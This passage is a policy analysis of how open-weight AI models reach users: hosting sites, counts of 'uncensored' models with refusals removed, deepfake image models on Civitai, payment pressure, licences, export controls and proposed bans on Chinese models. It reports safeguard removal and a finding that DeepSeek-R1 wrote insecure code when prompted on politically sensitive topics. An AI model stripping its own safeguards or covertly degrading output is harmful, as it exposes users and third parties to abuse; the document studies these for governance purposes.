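Safeguards that need the user's consent are still useful for the many people who don't want to remove them. They fail against anyone else, including people with no technical skill. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the original developer's. Ordinary users can't fine-tune a large model, but they can use the result if even one member of another group does it and shares it.

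The same is true of filtered knowledge if somebody pays to restore it and publishes the model, although fewer people will do so because it costs more. Nobody needs to restore the knowledge if another public model of similar ability still has it. A developer that filters its data therefore depends on the cooperation of other developers rather than that of its users, and models already published without filtering will remain available.

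## Hosting sites and other points of distribution

Most people who want a model without its safeguards download a copy that someone else has altered. They can find the download site with a search engine, and the copy comes in a form their computer can run. Hosting sites, volunteers, software makers, cloud companies and payment firms all help to deliver such copies, and any of them can refuse to do so.

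### From publication to the device

A developer normally publishes weights on a hosting site. The largest, Hugging Face, held more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to AI Forensics, a European non-profit. Other people then quantize the files and convert them to formats that laptop programs can read. For example, the company Unsloth released compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1 that run on high-end consumer machines, although the original needs several servers (Sokhansanj, 2025, *Local AI Governance*).

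Some programs make models easy to download and run. Ollama, for example, has its own library of compressed models and lets a user download and start one with a single command. Mirror sites keep copies of popular models, and some users share them through file-sharing networks, where people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server.

| Point in the chain | Who can refuse | What remains after a refusal |
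|---|---|---|
| Hosting site | Hugging Face, Civitai, ModelScope | Copies on other sites and on users' disks |
| Repackaging | The repackager, or the site that stores the files | The original, which anyone with some skill can convert |
| One-click program | Ollama, LM Studio | Installation by hand |
| Cloud host | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, smaller firms | Foreign hosts, or the user's own machine |
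| Payment | Card networks and processors | Anything people share for free |
| File sharing | No one company | The file, while anyone still shares it |

Many users never download the developer's original file. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face that traced how downloaded models derive from one another, attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned versions, 16% to versions with further general training and 4% to quantized versions. Some of these come from the original developer, but a rule that covers only original releases could still miss many of the downloads.

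### How many altered models there are

The most detailed count of altered text models is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people uploaded 3,471 original models with their refusals deliberately removed and 8,164 repackaged copies of such models.

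That is an average of 2.4 copies for each original, but the number varies widely. Other accounts repackaged one producer's 192 models about 1,800 times. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

At least 1,055 accounts produced uncensored models, and 61% of them published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. 10a Labs therefore calls the repackagers the narrowest point in the chain and expects action against a few of them to affect availability more than action against producers.

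That is probably true in the short run, but evidence from the three accounts suggests that the effect would fade. One of them disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data, and copies of its files still circulate. Uncensored models are a small part of another account's collection of more than 26,000, so closing that account would mostly hurt people who use ordinary models. Repackaging also takes little skill, and a new volunteer could replace one who leaves.

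Ease of installation seems to matter more than the number of models on offer. The researchers found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, as Ollama's library matured. An automated tool that nearly quadrupled the production of uncensored models did not appear until November. Installation instructions mentioned Ollama in 43% of the applications and a direct download from Hugging Face in 14%. The timing alone can't prove that Ollama caused the growth, since small models were also improving quickly that year.

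GPT-5 classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or malware, and the rest as usable for either good or harmful purposes. Nobody checked its classifications by hand, so all these counts are approximate. They also leave out ModelScope, private collections and direct file sharing.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. They averaged 15,461 downloads, or about 179 million in total. The tenth most downloaded had 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total. Downloads overstate the number of users, because servers often fetch the same file repeatedly. Many people also use these models for harmless purposes, such as writing fiction that an ordinary model refuses to write. Removing refusals does not always work. In an earlier count by Sokhansanj, cited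 by 10a Labs, uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

The evidence of abuse is clearer for image models, because many have only one purpose. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected data on every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and they had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Most were small add-ons that teach a general image model to draw one particular person. With a 24-gigabyte graphics card, making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

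The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 versions of two popular image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Versions made to depict real people were far more common on Civitai than on Hugging Face, and 96% of them depicted women.

| Versions made to depict a real person | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

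Hugging Face prohibited content depicting people without their consent. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages, but at the time it allowed models that could make them, as long as the sample images were not sexual. The difference in rules may explain part of the gap. The comparison is rough, because the two sites also attract different users and the researchers had to select models somewhat differently on each.

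### What hosting sites do

A host's rules matter only if someone enforces them. Hawkins and colleagues found no sign of consent in any of the nearly 200 models of real people on Hugging Face, and suspect that the site mostly waits for complaints. Civitai was more active against sexual images of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such images and removing another 5 to 10 models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making photorealistic images of children, so a host can evidently keep some material off its site by looking for it.

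Enforcement can also be arbitrary. Hugging Face removed models that made the Chinese leader Xi Jinping appear to sing but left up similar models of Joe Biden, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported.

A less drastic measure is to make users request access. An uploader on Hugging Face can require users to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before they download a model, and can approve requests automatically or one at a time. This discourages casual misuse and gives the developer a list of names, but any approved user can upload a copy without these requirements.

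Removing a model from a hosting site has the same weakness. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a section of the forum 4chan known for abusive posts, but people had already downloaded it, and copies stayed available elsewhere.

Hosts have much more power over models that run on their own servers. Hugging Face offers "Spaces", pages where visitors can try a model in the browser. For AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), investigators set up their own Spaces and monitored the requests people made. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The sample is weak evidence about Hugging Face as a whole, because visitors came to these particular Spaces to make or edit images.

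The investigators also reviewed nearly 500 existing Spaces. Only 3% showed any evidence of checking the output, and none checked the requests, according to a US senator's letter to Hugging Face's chief executive (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Hugging Face runs the servers for Spaces, so it could filter requests as the developer of a closed model can, even when the model's weights are open.

### Payment companies and Civitai

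Civitai tightened its rules after pressure from payment companies. In May 2025 its card processor cut it off, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that users could no longer buy the site's currency or start new memberships by card. The same month, Civitai banned all models of real people, citing the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

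Users had already begun to organise an archive on the chat service Discord. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai a few months earlier. The archive therefore kept a minority of the models publicly available, although its organisers may have chosen the most popular. No study has measured whether people made fewer images as a result.

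Another image site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure. In October 2025, Civitai announced a separate site that accepts card payments and has no adult content, while its main site continued to offer adult material through a different currency (Civitai, 2025).

Payment companies can act within days and across borders, without a court finding that anybody broke the law. The lack of court review is also the main objection to relying on them, because they answer to their shareholders, may restrict legal material to protect their reputation, and don't have to give the people affected a hearing. Their influence depends on a site's need for money, so they can do little about a free archive and nothing about a file-sharing network.

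### Why model cards do little downstream

Hosts could also make sure people know what they are downloading. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 cards included some safety information. Only 106 models came with an acceptable use policy.

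Popular models were no better documented than others. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much information a model card contained about safety and related matters, while the developer's identity mattered a great deal. Users don't seem to avoid badly documented models, so market pressure is unlikely to improve documentation.

Chae and colleagues identify two main gaps in the model cards. Many warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the model was tested or when its safeguards fail, so a business can't use the warning to judge its own risk. Cards also rarely disclose which other models supplied training data, so a company that builds on a distilled model may not know where its behaviour, including its refusals, came from. Use policies have a separate problem, because most of these models have standard open-source licences, which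 leave little room to restrict use.

The paper proposes a standard safety card that would list a model's ancestors, the source of its safety training and the results of specific tests. Hosts could require parts of it at upload. The card would help honest developers and businesses, who have reasons to read it, but a person who wants a model without safeguards could also use it to find one. Some uploaders already advertise such models by putting "uncensored" in the model's name.

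Developers also write their own cards, so whoever alters a model can omit the change. Software may help detect such omissions. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) introduces a free scanner that records a model's internal activity on pairs of contrasting prompts and includes reference results for popular models. A host could scan and label each upload automatically, which would at least stop somebody from passing off an altered model as the original.

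### Proposals to bar Chinese models

In the United States, the debate about distribution in 2026 has mostly concerned models from China. In 2025, officials considered putting Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, issuing an official warning, making American hosts liable for security breaches, and using powers over supply chains, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Colleagues who feared holding back innovation stopped all four measures. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived interest in such measures, but as of late November the government had not restricted the commercial use of Chinese models.

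Proposals since then have been narrower than a general ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes the two main bills, and *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Hindustan Times) describes the latest idea from the White House and Treasury.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Status |
|---|---|---|
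| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies, and firms that sell them software built on Chinese models | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Department of Defense | Not yet law; final defence package pending in early December |
| Public disclosure | American companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |

On 20 November, two House committees issued a report with 12 recommendations. These include banning Chinese AI models in federal systems and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. None of these measures would stop a private person from running a Chinese model at home.

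Supporters of restrictions raise several concerns. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay in Just Security, points to hidden flaws. When the security firm CrowdStrike mentioned topics sensitive for the Chinese government to DeepSeek-R1, the model became up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code. The essay also argues that such models spread Chinese official views even when they run entirely on American machines.

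These worries call for different remedies. A company can protect itself from insecure code by testing a model or choosing another one, and government purchasing rules are well suited to that problem. But those rules don't stop criminals from using the model to attack others. People also remove safeguards from both Western and Chinese models. In 10a Labs' data, 57% of the uncensored models and copies derive from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones, although the two have been roughly level among new uploads since mid-2025.

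### What a ban could and could not reach

The Commerce Department can restrict foreign information technology that threatens national security, and Just Security suggests that it could use this power to forbid American firms to host Chinese models or send traffic to Chinese services. The department has taken similar steps before, prohibiting the products of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and restricting a whole category of Chinese and Russian technology for connected cars in January 2025.

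A hosting ban would affect the largest models most, since very few people can run them at home. If American clouds dropped Kimi K3, most of its American users would have to find a foreign host or switch models. People can run a small model such as Qwen3.8 27B at home, so they need no host after the first download.

Putting a developer on the US Entity List would have only a limited effect on downloads of its models. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) notes that the list restricts exports of American goods and technology to the listed company. A download moves technology in the opposite direction. Zhipu is already on the list, yet the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have used its models. A listing may still deter companies from using a developer's models. In *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley advises clients to check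 a developer for trade restrictions before they deploy its model.

No prohibition can recall the copies people already have. Altered models create a further difficulty. In an essay for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras asks whether a ban would cover an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a model that an American start-up had improved, or a version that a European site hosts. The Senate's defence bill tries to answer this for the military by including "derivative models", defined as those substantially derived from a listed company's model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging.

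An expert can usually identify quantized copies and light fine-tunes by comparing their weights with the original's. Distillation is harder to prove because the new model need not share any of the old one's weights. The word "substantially" is also open to dispute. If a small fraction of an American model's training text came from Qwen, a supplier can't be sure whether that counts. Large contractors may therefore avoid Chinese models altogether, while a hobbyist who renames a file will probably go unnoticed.

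Pressure on cloud companies can also backfire. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, wrote that the government should create enough regulatory risk to deter companies in regulated industries from using Chinese models, but not so much that the big clouds stop serving them. Start-ups would then move to "sketchier providers", he argued. OpenAI competes with these models, but the argument is sound. A large cloud company knows its customers and can respond to a court order, whereas if those customers move to their own machines, no provider has logs of their use.

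Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* instead proposes making access to the American market depend on safety tests for every model, whatever its origin. This would target dangerous models better than a rule based on nationality, but it would still work only through companies that want to do business in the United States.

### Where export controls can still act

Export controls, the rules on sending goods and technology abroad, work best while someone still has exclusive possession of the technology. Once weights are on a public website, there is no single shipment to stop. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points.

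Hosted models are one point of distribution. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. The order was blunt, but it worked because Anthropic still held the only authorised copies.

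A government can also stop weights from leaving the country. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), China's draft controls of October 2026 might cover uploads to foreign websites. Their technical thresholds include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters and a top-ten place worldwide on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold. A 27-billion-parameter laptop model is far below it and, by the earlier estimate of training computation for a model of that size, also below the computation threshold. The draft would not restrict foreigners' access to certain hosted services, so Chinese companies could keep selling access to a model whose weights they could no longer publish.

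The American government's main remaining means of control is restricting the computing power needed to develop new models. A rule in force since 19 November covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing.

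Such delays would lengthen the adaptation period, but they depend on how well Chinese chips can replace the missing Nvidia ones. One analyst told VOA that this should become clear in 2027. Delays to the largest models would also take time to affect personal devices, because developers can keep distilling existing large models into small ones.

### Whether weights are protected speech

A law requiring a licence to publish weights in the United States would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

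The closest precedents concern computer code. In 1999, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's licensing scheme unlawfully restrained its publication. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in 2001 a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It agreed that code was speech but found that the law targeted what the program did rather than the ideas in it.

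It is unclear whether model weights count as expression. People can read source code, but they don't read weights to learn what a developer thinks, and a training process sets the numbers without a person choosing them. However, researchers publish weights to share their results, and other researchers learn from studying them. If a court saw weights mainly as a working tool, the government could probably regulate them if it had a good reason and kept the rule reasonably narrow. If the court saw them as expression, the government would find it very hard to defend requiring a licence before publication.

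Chinese developers operating outside the United States can't claim First Amendment rights, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating overseas have none. Americans who want to host or receive the models might be able to. In 1965 the Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it. More recently it upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, chiefly because the app collected data on Americans. That justification would be much weaker for a model that runs on a laptop and sends no data back to its developer.

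Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to review films before release only with a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. Similar safeguards for weights would limit the damage from a mistaken refusal, though officials would need good tests ready to decide quickly.

### Regulating conduct or code

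In his essay for the Atlantic Council, Schnapper-Casteras argues that the government should "focus on conduct, not code". Prosecutors can pursue people who steal trade secrets or use false accounts to copy a hosted model, and agencies can decline to buy products they distrust. A general ban on Chinese models would burden everyone who uses them lawfully. He cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. He compares the proposals with earlier alarms over strong encryption and Bitcoin, neither of which led to an outright ban. He is a partner in a venture capital firm and has an interest in cheap models for start-ups, but that doesn't make the survey or the history wrong.

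His argument is strongest for general-purpose models. The same copy of Qwen can write a phishing email or teach somebody French, and a host can't tell which it will do. The argument is much weaker for a model trained to produce pictures of one woman without her consent. Almost any use of that model is itself misconduct, so removing it takes little from lawful users.

Punishing conduct also depends on catching the offender. People who misuse a model at home may rarely be caught, and the victim of a fake image may never learn who made it. This is the best reason to make access harder, even though determined people will get around it. Suppose 100,000 people would try an undressing tool if it were one click away, and each extra step makes half of them give up. If they have to find a mirror, convert the file and install it by hand, 12,500 remain. The total harm might fall by a smaller proportion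 than the number of users, because the keenest users are likely to make the most images, but many potential victims would still be spared. The same three steps would do almost nothing to prevent a harm that needs only one skilled attacker.

The extra steps last only until somebody removes them, which repackagers and archivists often do for free. Hosts have to keep looking for re-uploads, and they need to coordinate. Civitai's ban, for example, became less effective when Hugging Face accepted the files.

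## Users, licences and community rules

Once someone has downloaded a model from a hosting site, they decide what to do with it. Developers and other users can still influence that decision through licences, default settings and community opinion. Their influence depends on who runs models at home and what those people want.

### How many people run models locally

In July 2026, the Czech polling agency STEM/MARK surveyed 506 adult internet users, 332 of whom used AI tools. According to MAM's *Dvě třetiny uživatelů AI nevědí o možnosti lokálního provozu* (2026), 34% of these 332 knew that some models can run on their own computer, and 9% ran one. That is about 30 people, or 6% of the full sample. If the same share of all Czech internet users ran local models, that would be several hundred thousand people, although some respondents may have mistaken an installed app for a local model.

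People who ran AI models locally were more often young and male. They tried more AI services than other people and used them for more kinds of tasks, including programming and data analysis. Of the people who used AI every day, 18% ran a model locally.

STEM/MARK concluded that privacy was not the main motive for local use, and found that local users worried less than others about data leaks. But local use may itself reduce that worry, since it lets people keep their data on their own devices. The survey included only about 30 local users, too few to tell whether it does.

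Surveys of developers produce much higher numbers because they count the use of open models however developers access them. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* covers 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Many presumably reached the open models through a hosted service. Traffic figures from hosted platforms undercount small models because they miss those that people run privately, as the software company Mozilla.ai notes in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*.

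### What members of r/LocalLLaMA want

There is better evidence about why people run models locally. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) is a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run and modify open models. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used a program to group the posts into 56 topics, chose 23 relevant to their questions, and selected the most discussed posts. The lead author then labelled the discussions by theme and reviewed the labels with the rest of the team.

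The paper gives two sizes for the final sample, 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments. With either sample, the study can identify opinions but can't show how common each one is. The most discussed posts probably overrepresent controversial subjects, and people who write on a forum are not typical of those who only install a program. The data also predate most of the models that people now run at home.

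Members wanted control over the model and their data. One complained that a provider had broken their workflow by changing a hosted model without notice. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it. Another member used models in therapy and had to keep patients' information private. Sokhansanj gives similar examples from other professions. Lawyers risk losing the legal protection of confidential documents if a provider logs them, and medical researchers have used local models to anonymise radiology reports. New Atlas' *Domesticating AI* describes its writer's local model, which controls the lights at home and still works when the internet doesn't.

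Forum members' cost estimates varied with how heavily they used their machines. One had processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 in electricity, when the cheapest paid service would have charged $400. Another calculated that Apple's M4 hardware would have to run at its limit for six years before it worked out cheaper than using OpenAI's models. Light users still save little by running models locally. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia says 'local AI is here'* puts the price of Nvidia's DGX Spark at $4,699, enough for almost 20 years of a $20-a-month subscription. Mozilla.ai argues in *AI Got Expensive. Now What?* (2026) that higher cloud prices are driving teams back to local models, but the company makes software for running them.

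Members also objected to limits set by others and wanted to choose their own standards. One compared a model restricted for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Members used uncensored models for purposes including horror stories and erotic role-play. Lee and colleagues point out that these users see a benefit in removing safeguards, which AI safety research treats as a danger of open release.

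Most of the members' arguments about misuse amounted to the claim that bad actors will exist whether or not models are available. That is true, but availability may still affect how many of them succeed. The members' stronger argument was that if trusted sites stopped offering models, people would get them from unknown sources through file sharing, which could expose them to tampered files. Civitai users did move banned models elsewhere, but mostly to Hugging Face.

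Some supporters of local models take misuse more seriously. In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, Raffel (2025) wants people to own models that fit their work and tastes, partly so that large AI companies don't capture all the gains from automation, but he calls malicious use his greater concern about open weights. He proposes making safeguards so hard to remove that misuse is no longer worthwhile, which means raising r in the compliance condition.

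The forum's members do cooperate on technical work, without anyone in charge. When one of them published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but couldn't afford to train larger versions, others donated computing power and produced models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Members also pooled their tests of quantized models, backed a common file format after repeated changes had broken their programs, and challenged benchmark results that looked selective.

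Users are unlikely to be as enthusiastic about restraint as they are about contributing. A contributor gets a better tool and some public gratitude. Somebody who decides against a harmful use gets no better tool, and no gratitude either, because nobody knows about the decision.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Depending on a provider for access to a model looked riskier after June 2026. When the US government barred Anthropic from offering Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreigners, the company withdrew both models from everyone. The newspaper Dawn reports that OpenAI agreed shortly afterwards to let the government decide whether to approve each customer for GPT-5.6. Haitham Mengad, a founder of a music start-up that had been using Fable, called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative.

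Usage moved in the same direction, but the restrictions can explain only part of the shift. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, though most of that period came before the order. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites a Mozilla figure showing that use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90% in June alone, which fits the timing better. However, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that month, and customers were already switching to open models because closed ones were becoming more expensive.

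OpenRouter's figures also leave out local use, and hardly anyone could run a model as large as GLM-5.2 at home. The restrictions probably pushed businesses towards other hosts or their own servers more than they pushed individuals towards running models on laptops. Still, the restrictions gave everyone a reason to want a copy that no company or government can withdraw. If a government makes closed models unreliable, some users will probably move to models it can't control.

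Capable open models from China may become less available. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told Dawn that if models at the level of Mythos are risky, China will not want them to be open either.

### What a licence can forbid

A developer that publishes weights can attach a licence that forbids certain uses. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), such licences made it possible to release BLOOM, a large open language model, while banning its use for surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. Meta's Llama licence also lists forbidden uses.

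Licences that restrict how a model may be used are in the minority. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Nearly 650,000 had a licence, and about 12% of those had one that restricted use. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had permissive open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use a model for any purpose.

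A licence is normally enforceable through copyright. The copyright owner can forbid others to copy a work, and so can permit copying on conditions. Someone who breaks such a condition may be infringing copyright even if they never signed anything, which is how a software company can enforce its terms against strangers.

Licences that rely on copyright may not work for models. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that anyone holds copyright in model weights, because copyright requires a human author and a training process sets the weights. They think that even if a court found enough human authorship, it would probably regard weights as functional objects that copyright doesn't protect. Chae and colleagues agree that protection is unlikely but note that no court has settled the matter.

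Without copyright, the developer must rely on contract, which binds only people who have agreed to it. Clicking "accept" before a download may count as agreement, but using a page with a link to a policy at the bottom often doesn't, because American courts have been sceptical of terms that users had no clear notice of. Many home users get a quantized copy from a third party and may never have seen the developer's terms.

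Some developers weaken their own restrictions. Qwen models made up 19.2% of Chae and colleagues' sample, and most of them were released under the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba has a separate usage policy for Qwen that forbids certain uses, but the model cards and licences didn't mention it. A user who read only the licence could therefore reasonably believe that any lawful use is allowed.

Even with a valid licence, a developer would still need a way to find out who is breaking it. McDuff and colleagues could count how many models had use restrictions but not how many people obeyed them, and they describe tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking". Software that scans code can detect a certain model in a product, but not what the product's customers do with it. Watermarks in a model's output might eventually help to trace violations, but they would help least with private use, where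 the output may never leave the device.

In the compliance condition, both q and L are small for a home user, since discovery is unlikely and the penalty is uncertain. A business, however, has customers, employees and competitors who might report it, and lawyers who read the terms before it adopts a model. Mozilla reports that 31% of buyers give priority to licensing terms, while members of r/LocalLLaMA observed that the commercial limits in restrictive licences would rarely affect an individual.

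Sokhansanj describes a plan to strengthen enforcement through a licence called CAITE, which would let a single trusted organisation sue violators on behalf of many developers. This would help small developers who can't afford a lawsuit, but the organisation would still have to find the violator and have rights it could enforce, possibly in a foreign court. He also sees restrictive terms as a problem for research on detecting fake images. Researchers who build detection software need to work with models that make such images, and the honest ones will obey a licence that forbids this.

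Use restrictions are still worth writing clearly, so that well-meaning people know what the developer considers unacceptable and companies have a rule to follow. Open-source advocates object even to these restrictions, because the standard definition of open source doesn't allow licences to discriminate between fields of use, on the principle that users should be free to run software for any purpose.

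### Sokhansanj's proposals

Sokhansanj argues that rules imposed from above generally fail for local AI. His 2025 paper suggests several arrangements that users might accept willingly, and presents them as a starting point for further work. No trial has measured how well any of them works on local models.

**Voluntary content labels** would record that a text or image came from an AI model. Open-source communities would agree on a standard, and professions such as journalism could adapt it to their own work. Members would enforce it through peer review, reputation and moderation, because anyone can remove the labelling code from a local model. Sokhansanj rejects compulsory tracing because it would expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Labels would spread only if people had simple tools and some reward for using them, and if someone paid for development. Readers would have to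 remember that a missing label doesn't mean a person made the content, since a propagandist won't add one.

**Safety settings that the user controls** would run in a software layer around the model. A therapist could block output that might harm vulnerable patients, a parent could set limits for a child, and a researcher could keep a log of sensitive work. The layer would also check the model for tampering and stop it at a boundary until the user gave permission to continue. It must be easy to use, work with popular local programs, and not slow the model down. According to Mozilla, users approve AI agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time, so frequent requests for permission might protect very few people.

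**Community oversight of open projects** relies on their developers working in public. Anyone can read the code, error reports and feature requests, and researchers have built a system that searches this material for ethical violations. Volunteers could flag dangerous projects and certify responsible ones. Sokhansanj warns that developers will see this as surveillance unless their own community runs it. Oversight also needs people who accept responsibility for acting on what they find. He cites studies in which developers assumed that someone earlier or later in the chain would deal with ethical problems, and in which contributors to a deepfake project believed that openness itself would reduce the harm.

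**Many overlapping centres of authority** could each handle part of the problem. National regulators, standards bodies, hosting sites, professional associations and user communities would try different rules and copy those that worked. This idea, called polycentric governance, comes from research on how metropolitan areas are governed. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later applied it to climate change, which no single government can solve alone. The bodies must share information and settle disputes. Otherwise, people with bad intentions can choose whichever body has the weakest rules, as they can already do by moving a model from one hosting site to another. Sokhansanj also wants the people affected to help write the rules, and gives the example of a project in which residents decided where to place air-quality sensors and what counted as a meaningful reading.

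**Legal protection for responsible actors**, or a safe harbour, would shield developers and users from liability for harm they could not reasonably have foreseen, provided they had taken specified precautions. Ohio gives similar protection to organisations that suffer a data breach despite following recognised security practices. Critics say such laws mainly give powerful companies immunity, so the proposal needs a clear definition of reasonable care and an independent body to maintain it. A California bill introduced in 2025 would have given this role to private organisations approved by the state, but only for model developers. Home users would be harder to protect because they would have to prove their precautions. They might do so by keeping a log, but would then lose some of the privacy that made local use attractive.

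Users have a reason to adopt the safety settings because the settings protect them and their families. Labels and oversight mostly benefit other people, so users will adopt them only in a community whose members care what the others think of them. A safe harbour attracts only people who already fear being sued.

### Ostrom's conditions

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) compares communities that managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for long periods without a central authority with others that failed. In the successful communities, it was clear who had a right to use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, and most users could take part in changing them. Monitors were users themselves or answered to them, and penalties started small and grew with repeated or serious offences. Users could settle disputes with little effort or expense, outside authorities let them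 organise, and larger systems had several layers of organisation.

In the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, for example, fishers drew lots for starting positions along the coast, and each boat moved to the next position every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. Anyone who cheated would meet the fisher whose turn it was, who had every reason to object, so monitoring took almost no effort.

A forum or a software project has some of these features, and a person alone with a model has hardly any.

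| Condition | Forum such as r/LocalLLaMA | Open software project | Person alone with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Weak, because anyone can read and new accounts are free | Clear for those who approve changes, but anyone may copy the code | Belongs to nothing |
| Users help make the rules | Partly, through public argument and volunteer moderators | Partly, and those who disagree can start their own version | Makes their own |
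| Mutual monitoring | Good for what people post | Good for the code | None |
| Graduated penalties | Warning, removed post, temporary or permanent ban | Rejected change, loss of the right to contribute | None |

The forum can punish members only by taking away something they value. In Lee and colleagues' sample, the median user had written one comment, so most would lose little if a moderator banned them. The core group of regular contributors has more to lose, and reputation probably matters a good deal to them. Banned members can still read the forum and keep every model already on their devices.

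Beginners also depend on the forum for technical help. Members complained of a steep learning curve and confusing installation, so newcomers need help from experienced users, who can pass on good habits along with the instructions. Lee and colleagues want developers to make local models easier to run, and program makers are already doing so. This helps users, but it removes one of the few reasons newcomers have to join a community.

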